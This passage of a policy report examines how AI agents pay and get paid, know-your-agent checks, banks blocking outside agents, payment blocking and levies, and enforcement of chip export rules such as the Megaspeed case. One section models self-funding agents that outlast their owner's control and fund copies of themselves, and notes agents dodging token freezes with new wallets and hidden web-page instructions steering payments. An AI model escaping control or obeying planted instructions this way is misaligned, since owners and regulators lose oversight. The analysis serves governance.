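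Agents that deal with outsiders usually have to pay and be paid in one of these ways. Payment companies could therefore enforce a rule about who may run agents without finding the chips the agents run on.

### How an agent pays a bill

Suppose the freight company in the previous section lets its agent hire a lorry for $800. The agent identifies itself and the company, then presents a mandate, which is the company's standing permission to hire lorries from approved hauliers, with a spending limit of perhaps $1,000 per booking and $5,000 a day. The bank or card issuer checks the payment against the mandate and authorises it, and settlement moves the money to the haulier. Somebody keeps a record of the instructions and the payment, which the company can use to dispute the bill if the lorry never arrives.

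*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), divides payments by AI agents into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets the customer's wishes, compares offers and proposes a payment. In the second, software with fixed rules approves or rejects the proposal. The third layer moves the money. Davidovic and Tourpe want to keep AI models out of the last two layers because a model can give different answers to the same request, while these layers should always produce the same result from the same input.

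If the agent misread a price and tried to pay $8,000, the second layer would block the payment because it was over the $1,000 limit. It would not stop the agent from paying an approved haulier $900 for a lorry that nobody needed.

The table shows who could refuse the payment at each stage.

| Stage | Card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The network or merchant can turn away an unknown agent | The bank can block the agent's login or connection | An exchange can refuse an account, but nobody vets a private wallet |
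| Mandate and spending limit | The issuer can decline | The bank can reject a payment outside the mandate | The wallet can refuse, if its owner set such limits |
| Authorisation | The issuer can decline | The paying bank can refuse | The key is enough, unless the issuer has frozen the tokens |
| Settlement | The network can suspend the merchant or its bank | The bank can sometimes stop a slow transfer, but rarely an instant one | Normally nobody can reverse it, but the issuer may freeze the tokens afterwards |
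| Record | The issuer can insist on proof of consent | The bank can insist on proof of consent | A public ledger shows the transfer but not who ordered it or why |
| Dispute | The issuer can reverse the payment or reject the claim | The bank may refund an unauthorised payment but refuse other claims | The payer has to ask the seller or go to court |

Some of the controls needed for agent payments already exist for bank transfers. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* describes electronic mandates in India, Hong Kong, Australia and Brazil that let customers limit what a third party may charge by amount, frequency and payee, and cancel the mandate in their banking app. In Britain, companies supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can start a bank payment for a customer who has explicitly consented, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Citi concludes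 that agent checks don't have to be invented from scratch. That seems right about consent, but an electronic mandate identifies the company that may take the money, not the agent that decided to take it.

Stablecoins are the hardest payment method to control. A technical standard called x402 lets an agent automatically pay a website that requests payment, for example for data or computing power. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by 18 January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to check their customers and to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. But an issuer's direct customers are mostly exchanges and other large firms. An agent that receives tokens from someone else's wallet may not be a customer of any firm, and it can create a new wallet in seconds if it expects the issuer to freeze the old one.

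Similar checks apply when an agent earns money. A business that wants to accept cards needs an account with a payment company, which will ask who owns the business. An agent needs only a wallet address to receive stablecoins. It would usually have to use an exchange to convert them to dollars, and the exchange has to identify its customers. But an agent that can pay for its computing in stablecoins may not need dollars.

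### Know-your-agent checks

A know-your-agent (KYA) check establishes which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. Banks need something like it because an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer. Shops similarly struggle to tell a customer's agent from a criminal's bot.

Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, is working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework for payments by AI agents. According to Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, a Swedish article drawing on Reuters and CNBC, each agent must be traceable to a verified operator, cardholder or company. The networks will judge agents against shared standards of security and behaviour, and will monitor transactions continuously. An agent registered with Ant would not have to register again with Visa or Mastercard, but each network would keep its own approval and risk procedures.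 The companies have not published a timetable or technical specification, or explained who will pay for mistaken purchases or how disputes will work.

A registered agent can still make a bad payment, for example if a fraudster hides instructions in a web page it reads. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, addressed this problem in a paper of 3 July 2026 on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Under SAFR, a financial institution would define what an agent may do, assess each action just before the agent carries it out, and keep records for later review. Fintech News Singapore reports that some actions would also trigger a human review. MAS developed SAFR with banks and technology firms, but Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance and does not set out what supervisors expect.

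Britain has so far mostly listed the questions without answering them. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which the Treasury published in July, recommends industry-led standards, with legislation where necessary, for legal liability when agents transact, KYA, and authentication between machines. On 24 November the FCA told firms to prepare for customers who use agents. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from digital wallets that agents control. It has not answered that question, although it plans a framework on agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution (The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026)).

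The largest unsettled question is who loses the money when an agent makes a mistake. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that under most payment laws, the bank is expected to trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised representative. The freight company gave its agent general permission to hire lorries but never ordered this particular one. If the agent invents an account number and pays a stranger, current rules don't make clear whether the payment was unauthorised, in which case the bank might have to refund it, or whether the company was careless. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September that disputes processes "do not involve all relevant parties". For example, the company that built the agent may have no part in a dispute between a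 cardholder and a shop.

Having a person approve every payment would solve some of this, but Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks this is unlikely to be realistic, according to Pinsent Masons. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest human approval only for large or risky payments. They also want "kill switches" that let several parties interrupt an agent's payments in stages, since a single central switch could fail or an attacker could take control of it. For example, a bank might first stop payments to new recipients and freeze everything only if that did not work. Limiting the size of each payment is a poor substitute for such controls if the owner has many agents, because their small payments add up.

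As it now stands, KYA would also do little about concentrated ownership. The haulier would learn that the agent works for the freight company, but not necessarily who owns the company or how many other agents that owner has. The networks would have to combine their records by beneficial owner to find out.

### What four American banks did in October 2026

The banks acted before there was any agreed KYA standard. Meta had launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States in September, and people were starting to let agents handle their money. National Law Review (2026) describes how three large American institutions blocked such agents and a fourth shifted the risk to its customers:

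- On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Agents can still read balances through data companies such as Plaid, but can't move money or pay bills. From 1 January 2027 the bank's terms will treat anything an agent does with a customer's login as the customer's own instruction.
- On 16 October Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that the firm was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to move clients' money, 10 to 20 times a week. It is developing connections that let agents see information but not make transfers.
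- Citigroup said the same day that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. It allows some read-only access.
- Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk. Terms that took effect on 24 November treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and let the bank cut off an agent at any time.

The new terms may not protect the banks completely. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers, and a bank's contract cannot waive that limit. The limit does not cover transfers made by a "person" to whom the customer gave the means of access, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Banks can argue that this exception covers an agent with the customer's password, but courts do not appear to have decided whether software counts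 as a person under the act.

The security concern is real, because an agent with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, leaves no separate trail and defeats checks the bank designed for humans. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop in September, saying Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Schwab's 10 to 20 attempts a week are very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, but the number could rise quickly if agents become popular.

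Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. A household with $10,000 in a current account paying 0.1% earns $10 a year. An agent could automatically move the money somewhere paying 3.3% to 5%, which would earn the household $330 to $500. Much of that gain would come from the bank, which now lends out the deposit and keeps most of the return. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

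JPMorgan's own behaviour partly supports its critics. The bank is testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). It blocks outside agents from doing roughly the same thing, although it can supervise its own tool much more closely. JPMorgan has also set no date for giving outside agents a safe way to make payments. Its 2025 dispute with Plaid over customers' data began with similar arguments about security and ended with Plaid paying for access.

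The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is reconsidering a 2024 rule on access to bank data, which banned banks from charging for access. A court has stopped the bureau from enforcing that rule. The bureau will have to decide whether banks can charge and who counts as a customer's representative. If companies that make AI agents also have to pay for access, Meta will find it easier than a start-up.

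In Britain, the need for a regulator's licence has had a similar effect. Muse launched there in November without access to bank balances, investments or mortgages. Meta says it wants to connect Muse to British banks but will first talk to regulators and obtain any licences it needs, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). The FCA can prosecute companies that offer regulated services without permission, and has warned that a company is not exempt just because it is called a technology provider.

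These restrictions would hardly affect a large private agent workforce, because they mainly concern consumers who share their passwords with another company's agent. A firm that runs its own agents can have them prepare payments in its accounting system and send those payments to the bank through an ordinary business connection. The bank would see payments from a customer it knows, and might not learn that an agent had chosen them.

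### Agents that pay their own way

An owner who pays an agent's bills can stop the agent by no longer paying. Income from outside weakens this control. An agent with a balance of *B* dollars, daily costs of *C* and daily income of *I* can keep running for:

days = *B* ÷ (*C* − *I*)

An agent that has $500, spends $20 a day and earns nothing can run for 25 days. If it earns $15 a day, it can run for 100 days, and if it earns $20 a day, it can run indefinitely.

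An agent that earns more than it spends could also pay for copies of itself. Suppose it starts with $500, earns $40 a day and spends $20. After 25 days it has saved another $500, enough to start a copy with the same reserve. If every copy found equally well-paid work, the number would double every 25 days, reaching 16 after 100 days. The copies would soon compete with one another and drive down the prices they could charge, so growth would probably slow well before there were thousands of them.

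People have tried to create agents that support themselves, with mixed results. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X. The chatbot later promoted a joke cryptocurrency, supporters sent it some, and its holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. This money came more from publicity than from useful work, and the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, still managed its wallet.

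In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Anthropic later reported that newer models did considerably better. The shop was still a sheltered test, because Anthropic supplied the model and most of the customers.

Some developers now design agents whose continued operation depends on their income. Automaton, open-source software that Conway Research released in early 2026, gives an agent a stablecoin wallet from which it pays for its computing, and the agent stops when the money runs out. Nobody appears to have published audited accounts showing that such an agent covered its costs over a long period. But early failures are weak evidence about what today's much better models could earn, and even an agent that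 loses money can do damage before its balance reaches zero.

### Payment blocking and the gambling precedent

A government could license the operators of large agent workforces and forbid banks and card networks to handle payments to unlicensed ones. The United States did something similar with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. The act prohibits gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most kinds of payment for illegal online bets. Since June 2010, rules under the act have required banks and card networks to have reasonable procedures to prevent such payments. Card networks can use codes that identify gambling merchants. For bank transfers, the rules rely mostly on the gambling company's bank to check what the company does.

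The act quickly deterred companies that wanted to stay respectable. PartyGaming, then one of the largest online poker companies, left the American market as soon as the act became law. PokerStars and Full Tilt stayed, and in 2011 federal prosecutors charged their founders and several people who had processed payments for them, alleging that they had disguised gamblers' deposits as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls from fake online shops. Offshore casinos still take American bets, often in cryptocurrency. Some banks also refused payments to casinos that New Jersey had licensed, because a cautious bank loses little by rejecting a lawful payment.

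Banks and card networks would find agent operators harder to recognise than casinos. A casino sells bets, which a card network can label with a code. Agents might sell bookkeeping, translation or software, and their customers' banks would see only an ordinary invoice. A licence register would help if payment companies asked every business that sold agents' work for its licence number. An operator who lied to get an account could then be charged with fraud, which might be easier to prove than harm caused by its agents.

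How much blocking it takes to stop an operator depends on its profit margin. If its revenue is *R* and its costs are *C*, the government must block more than this share of the revenue to make it run at a loss:

1 − *C* ÷ *R*

If an operator earns $1 million a month and has costs of $800,000, a government can make it lose money by blocking just over 20% of its revenue, but if its costs are only $300,000, the government must block over 70%. Even if the government blocked 90%, the lower-cost operator would lose $200,000 a month and could still run for ten months on savings of $2 million. Blocking revenue is therefore least effective against very profitable agents, which are the ones most likely to make somebody powerful.

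Payment blocking would still be useful against careless or marginal operators, and it would give customers a reason to prefer licensed operators. It would be weakest against an agent that takes stablecoins from customers abroad and spends them on computing there.

### Taxing revenue instead of blocking it

A revenue levy is meant instead to raise money from operators while letting them continue. A 10% levy would take $100,000 a month from the operator in the example, leaving it with $600,000 if its costs were $300,000. An operator with the same revenue but costs of $950,000 would go from a $50,000 profit to a $50,000 loss. A revenue levy can therefore drive out the operators with the thinnest margins while having little effect on the most profitable ones. A tax on profits would avoid this, but companies can understate profits more easily than sales.

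Blocking and taxing can also work against each other. A levy is easiest to collect when operators use ordinary banks, but blocking pushes unlicensed operators towards stablecoins and foreign accounts. A government could try to tax them anyway, as the United States does with gambling, where it taxes legal bets at 0.25% and illegal ones at 2%. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968) the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict a gambler for failing to register and pay a related tax, because registering and paying would have exposed him to prosecution for gambling. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so the ruling would mostly protect people who ran agents in their own names.

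Senator Sanders's share bill would miss agents that work inside a company, because its $200 million threshold is for AI receipts. A token tax could cover them, since it is based on how much a model is used, even if nobody buys the result. However, an owner running a model on private chips would have to report its own usage.

### Work that produces no payment

Blocking payments or imposing a revenue levy would not affect the insurer in the previous section, because its 30,000 agents work only for the insurer and bill no one. A government could restrict the agents by stopping customers from paying their premiums, but that would shut down the whole insurance company.

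Payments to the insurer's suppliers are a slightly better target. If the agents run on rented chips, the government could tell the cloud company not to accept the insurer's regular payments, though telling it to close the account would be simpler. An owner with its own chips makes even fewer payments. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 7 MW that 5,000 H100s need would cost about $13,400 a day, which the owner could pay as one monthly electricity bill. A bank would have no reason to question that bill, and a government that already knew about the site could cut off its power instead.

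## The rules applied to four kinds of owner

A restriction works only if somebody notices a breach and has the power to act on it. The most public test of US chip controls so far is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and former Nvidia partner. US authorities suspect it diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and prosecutors have not announced any charges against it.

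### The Megaspeed case

The Commerce and Justice Departments published their own timeline on 16 November 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

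The two departments did not date this transfer. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, place it in late 2025 and report that Commerce agents had been investigating for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. That sequence does not prove that Nvidia caused the transfer. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and agencies often pass suspected crimes to prosecutors. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce.

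The case became a scandal at the end of October 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later admitted to an affair with her. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* names the six as Megaspeed (Thailand), PT Megaspeed International, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. These were Commerce's first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

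A committee of five departments listed the seven companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would become involved. The listing is not a finding of guilt. BIS will normally refuse them a licence for anything covered by US export rules.

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan and Commerce had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that a listed company can expect a refusal where others would get a case-by-case decision. This is convincing for the most advanced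 chips, but Megaspeed may still be able to buy less powerful ones made abroad.

The listing also covers only the companies it names. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have extended listings to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, officials must find and name each affiliate separately.

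### Allegations and findings

Much of what the press has reported about Megaspeed remains unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation groundless.

The closest thing to an official finding is a warning from Singapore police, which does not concern diversion. They warned Alice Huang for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The police had also looked into whether she made false declarations when servers were bought, but did not find enough evidence of an offence. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people.

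The Times also alleged that Alibaba had used Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, where Speedmatrix ran the hardware for it. YTL, which owns the data centre, calls the allegation speculative and unsubstantiated, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. MSFusion says it has no equity relationship with Megaspeed, and Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to review its stock of GPUs. Alibaba says the listing of Apex is "erroneous" because Apex has never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Even if Apex has never done so, the Times' allegation could be true, because Alibaba could have used chips in Malaysia without anyone moving them to China.

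Nvidia's account also has a gap. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Senators reminded him that in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed, he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion". Huang testified that he did not recall when he learned of the general counsel's decision, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

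### Moonshot's servers

Moonshot AI is the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused it on X of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot did not comment at the time, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations, according to MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี*.

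This is still an accusation, although some people now repeat it as fact. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times in November that Thailand had hosted servers that Moonshot used to train its Kimi K3 model. His only source was the White House. Moonshot was not among the seven companies that Commerce listed that month.

Even if the claim is true, whether Moonshot broke the law depends on how it got the chips. If it bought the servers, the sale needed a US licence, because the requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever the chips are. If it only rented them in July, the legality is much less clear because it depends on BIS's new reading of its 2023 control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past rentals as contestable.

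Four unnamed sources told CNBC that Moonshot had tried to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, and one of them mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more. None said that Moonshot had closed a deal. One source described a proposal that Moonshot pay 30–50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer would. Cloud companies and their lenders wanted this money as protection against a future ban similar to the remote-access rule that came later, in November 2026.

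The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* reports that Bloomberg separately found filings with Beijing regulators showing that Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, Moonshot was renting 256 chips, or about 13.8 million TPP, slightly above the threshold in the November rule. The rule would apply only if the servers were outside China; if they were inside, the question would be how the chips got there.

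### How much officials can enforce

Even if Commerce opened the Megaspeed investigation on the last day of 2024, it took almost 23 months to list the company. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, within weeks of the request for its records. A supplier can act much faster than a government, but Nvidia did not have to publish its reasons or offer an appeal, and it chose when to start asking questions about a major customer.

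The government has had more success against individuals. According to the joint statement, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six other investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Those cases concern physical chips, whereas a case about remote use would need evidence of who logged in and how much computing power they used. The data centre holds most of that evidence.

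Inspecting every site would take a long time. Malaysia alone has 55 approved data-centre projects in operation. If one team spent two weeks on each inspection, including preparation and write-up, visiting them all would take more than two years, and the first results would be out of date well before the end. BIS therefore has to rely on chip sellers to question their customers and on foreign governments to share what they know. Fedasiuk, who supports the November rule, expects its success to depend on enforcement.

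### Four owners compared

The following four cases use the figures from earlier sections.

- **Citizen:** An American buys 5,000 H100s with savings, installs them in Texas and runs up to 50,000 agents that work only for the owner.
- **SPV:** A special-purpose vehicle in Texas borrows most of the money for another 5,000 H100s. Twenty investors each own 5% of it, and one American tenant runs agents on all the chips.
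- **Foreign renter:** A Singapore company whose parent is in Beijing rents 2,000 H100s at a Malaysian data centre through a local reseller.
- **Earning agent:** An agent set up by an American earns $40 a day from customers and spends $20 of it on rented compute.

In the table, "identifies" means somebody with power to act would learn who controls the activity. For the SPV, this is mainly whoever controls the tenant. "Stops" means the party with power to act could end the activity or cut off its supply of chips. The proposals are not yet law, and Congress would have to turn those marked "no bill" into legislation.

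| Control | Authority and status | Citizen | SPV | Foreign renter | Earning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 remote-access rule | BIS, in force | Neither | Neither | Identifies, and stops new chips | Neither |
| Entity List | Five US departments, in force | Neither | Neither | Stops the reseller from buying chips, if listed | Neither |
| Foreign-investment screening | CFIUS, in force | Neither | Both, but only for foreign investors with enough influence | Neither | Neither |
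| Loan conditions | Lender, by contract | Neither | Both | Both, if the data centre has a strict lender | Neither |
| Closing a cloud account | Cloud provider, by contract | Neither | Neither | Stops | Stops |
| Customer checks | Banks and exchanges, in force | Neither | Neither | Neither | Both, if the agent uses an account |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS, if the Senate also passes it | Neither | Neither | Both, once BIS writes the rules | Neither |
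| Chip register that also records tenants | US agency, no bill | Identifies | Identifies | Neither | Neither |
| Licence to operate a large cluster | US agency, no bill | Both | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Compulsory A-corps for agents that deal with the public | US agency, no bill | Neither | Both, if the tenant's agents deal with the public | Both, if its agents deal with Americans | Both |

The table omits size limits because these owners are too small for them to apply. A cap of 3 million H100-equivalents is 600 times what the citizen has, and Senator Sanders's share tax would not apply to a citizen who sells nothing. The wording of Sanders's moratorium on building data centres leaves unclear whether it would cover the two Texas sites if they were new.

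No control in force covers the citizen. The chip seller and the electricity company each know something about the cluster, but neither has to report it to anyone who could act. Prosecutors could still intervene if they had evidence of a crime. With a chip register, the government would know that the cluster existed, but officials could refuse or stop it only if the law required an operating licence, and no legislature has yet enacted that requirement.

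The rules cover the SPV less well than they appear to. Supervision depends mainly on one lender, which would lose income if the tenant left. Each investor's 5% stake is below the reporting threshold of most ownership registers. Requiring the tenant to hold an operating licence would add a second control that did not depend on the lender's interests.

A lender can also be the party regulators most need to know about. The Financial Times reported that Apex lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its whole business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. This does not show that Alibaba controlled the chips, but a test that counted only shares would miss the loan.

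### Where enforcement depends on another country

The foreign renter faces more controls than the other three, many of them from the United States. These controls back each other up less than the table suggests, because most depend on somebody in Malaysia saying truthfully who is using the chips. The reseller makes this harder, since the data centre may know only the reseller's name. The November rule pressures the data centre to identify the user, but only while it still wants American chips.

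American investigators also need permission to work abroad. The 2025 inspection of Megaspeed went ahead with Singapore's help. Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* quotes a Singaporean minister's promise to assist foreign investigations where appropriate "and to the extent our law permits". HeadTopics reported in a headline that Indonesian police had found empty server racks in an FBI-linked raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary. The empty racks do not show whether servers had been there or, if so, where they went.

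Malaysia's trade ministry said after the listing that it would advise data centres not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. This advice is weaker than an order, but a data centre that ignored it would risk its own supply of American chips. Malaysian customs officers are helping the ministry find out whether anyone re-exported chips that Speedmatrix imported. Only Malaysia can readily compel local companies to hand over the relevant records.

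Nvidia could limit the renter without any government's help. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers. This limit is much looser than the November rule. A cloud company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, or about 78 million TPP, more than six times the rule's threshold.

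The earning agent depends on a cloud provider and a bank. Either could cut it off, but neither has much reason to investigate an account that spends $20 a day. If the provider and the customers are abroad and the customers pay in stablecoins, the United States has to ask a foreign government or the stablecoin's issuer for help. Compulsory A-corps would work less well in countries without the same law.

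None of the proposals in the table covers all four cases. An operating licence for large clusters would cover the citizen and the SPV's tenant, but not the renter, whose chips are in Malaysia, or the agent, which is too small to meet the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to cover the agent would mean licensing almost everyone who rents a server.

### The cost to an ordinary firm

Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much of a burden the November rule places on law-abiding companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts "a significant new compliance burden" on companies throughout the supply chain. Fedasiuk thinks a data centre may only need to collect basic customer information, most of which it should already have. BIS estimates that its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to fill in.

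A rough calculation with illustrative figures suggests both views are reasonable. Suppose a Malaysian-owned cloud company with 200 customers, none of them Chinese, wants another 1,000 H100s.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who owns the customers | 200 customers × 3 hours × $100 | $60,000 |
| One compliance officer | Salary and overheads | $150,000 |
| Outside lawyers | Contracts and licence applications | $50,000 |
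| Total | | $260,000 |

If the new chips rent for $2.50 an hour and are busy 70% of the time, they bring in about $15.3 million a year. The paperwork costs 1.7% of that, a burden the company can afford. A three-month wait for the licence would lose the company about $3.8 million in revenue, roughly 15 times the yearly cost of the paperwork, although it would save some electricity.

Its American competitors in Malaysia are exempt from this licence, so they would not have to wait. A Norwegian company with no restricted customers would also avoid the delay, but would still need to do most of the checks. The burden on an honest firm therefore depends a good deal on where it is and who owns it. Until 19 January 2027, companies can ask BIS to change the rule. A deadline for deciding simple applications would help the Malaysian firm more than a shorter form would.

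An American drug company using 1,000 H100s to model proteins has no such costs today, but it would need an operating licence if Congress required one above 12 million TPP. The application might cost about as much as the Malaysian company's paperwork. If the chips also stood idle for three months during the review, they would lose around 8% of their value at the depreciation rate used earlier, or about $2.5 million on a $31 million purchase. A regulator could avoid most of this loss by deciding before the chips arrived, or by letting low-risk owners register and start work immediately.

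Mistakes would do much more harm than delays. If MSFusion is independent of Megaspeed, as it claims, the listing has cut it off from American technology because of someone else's conduct. A listed company can ask the government to take it off the list, but its suppliers will probably stop selling to it in the meantime. Regulators could make similar mistakes under a domestic licensing scheme, and a small firm might run out of money before it won an appeal.
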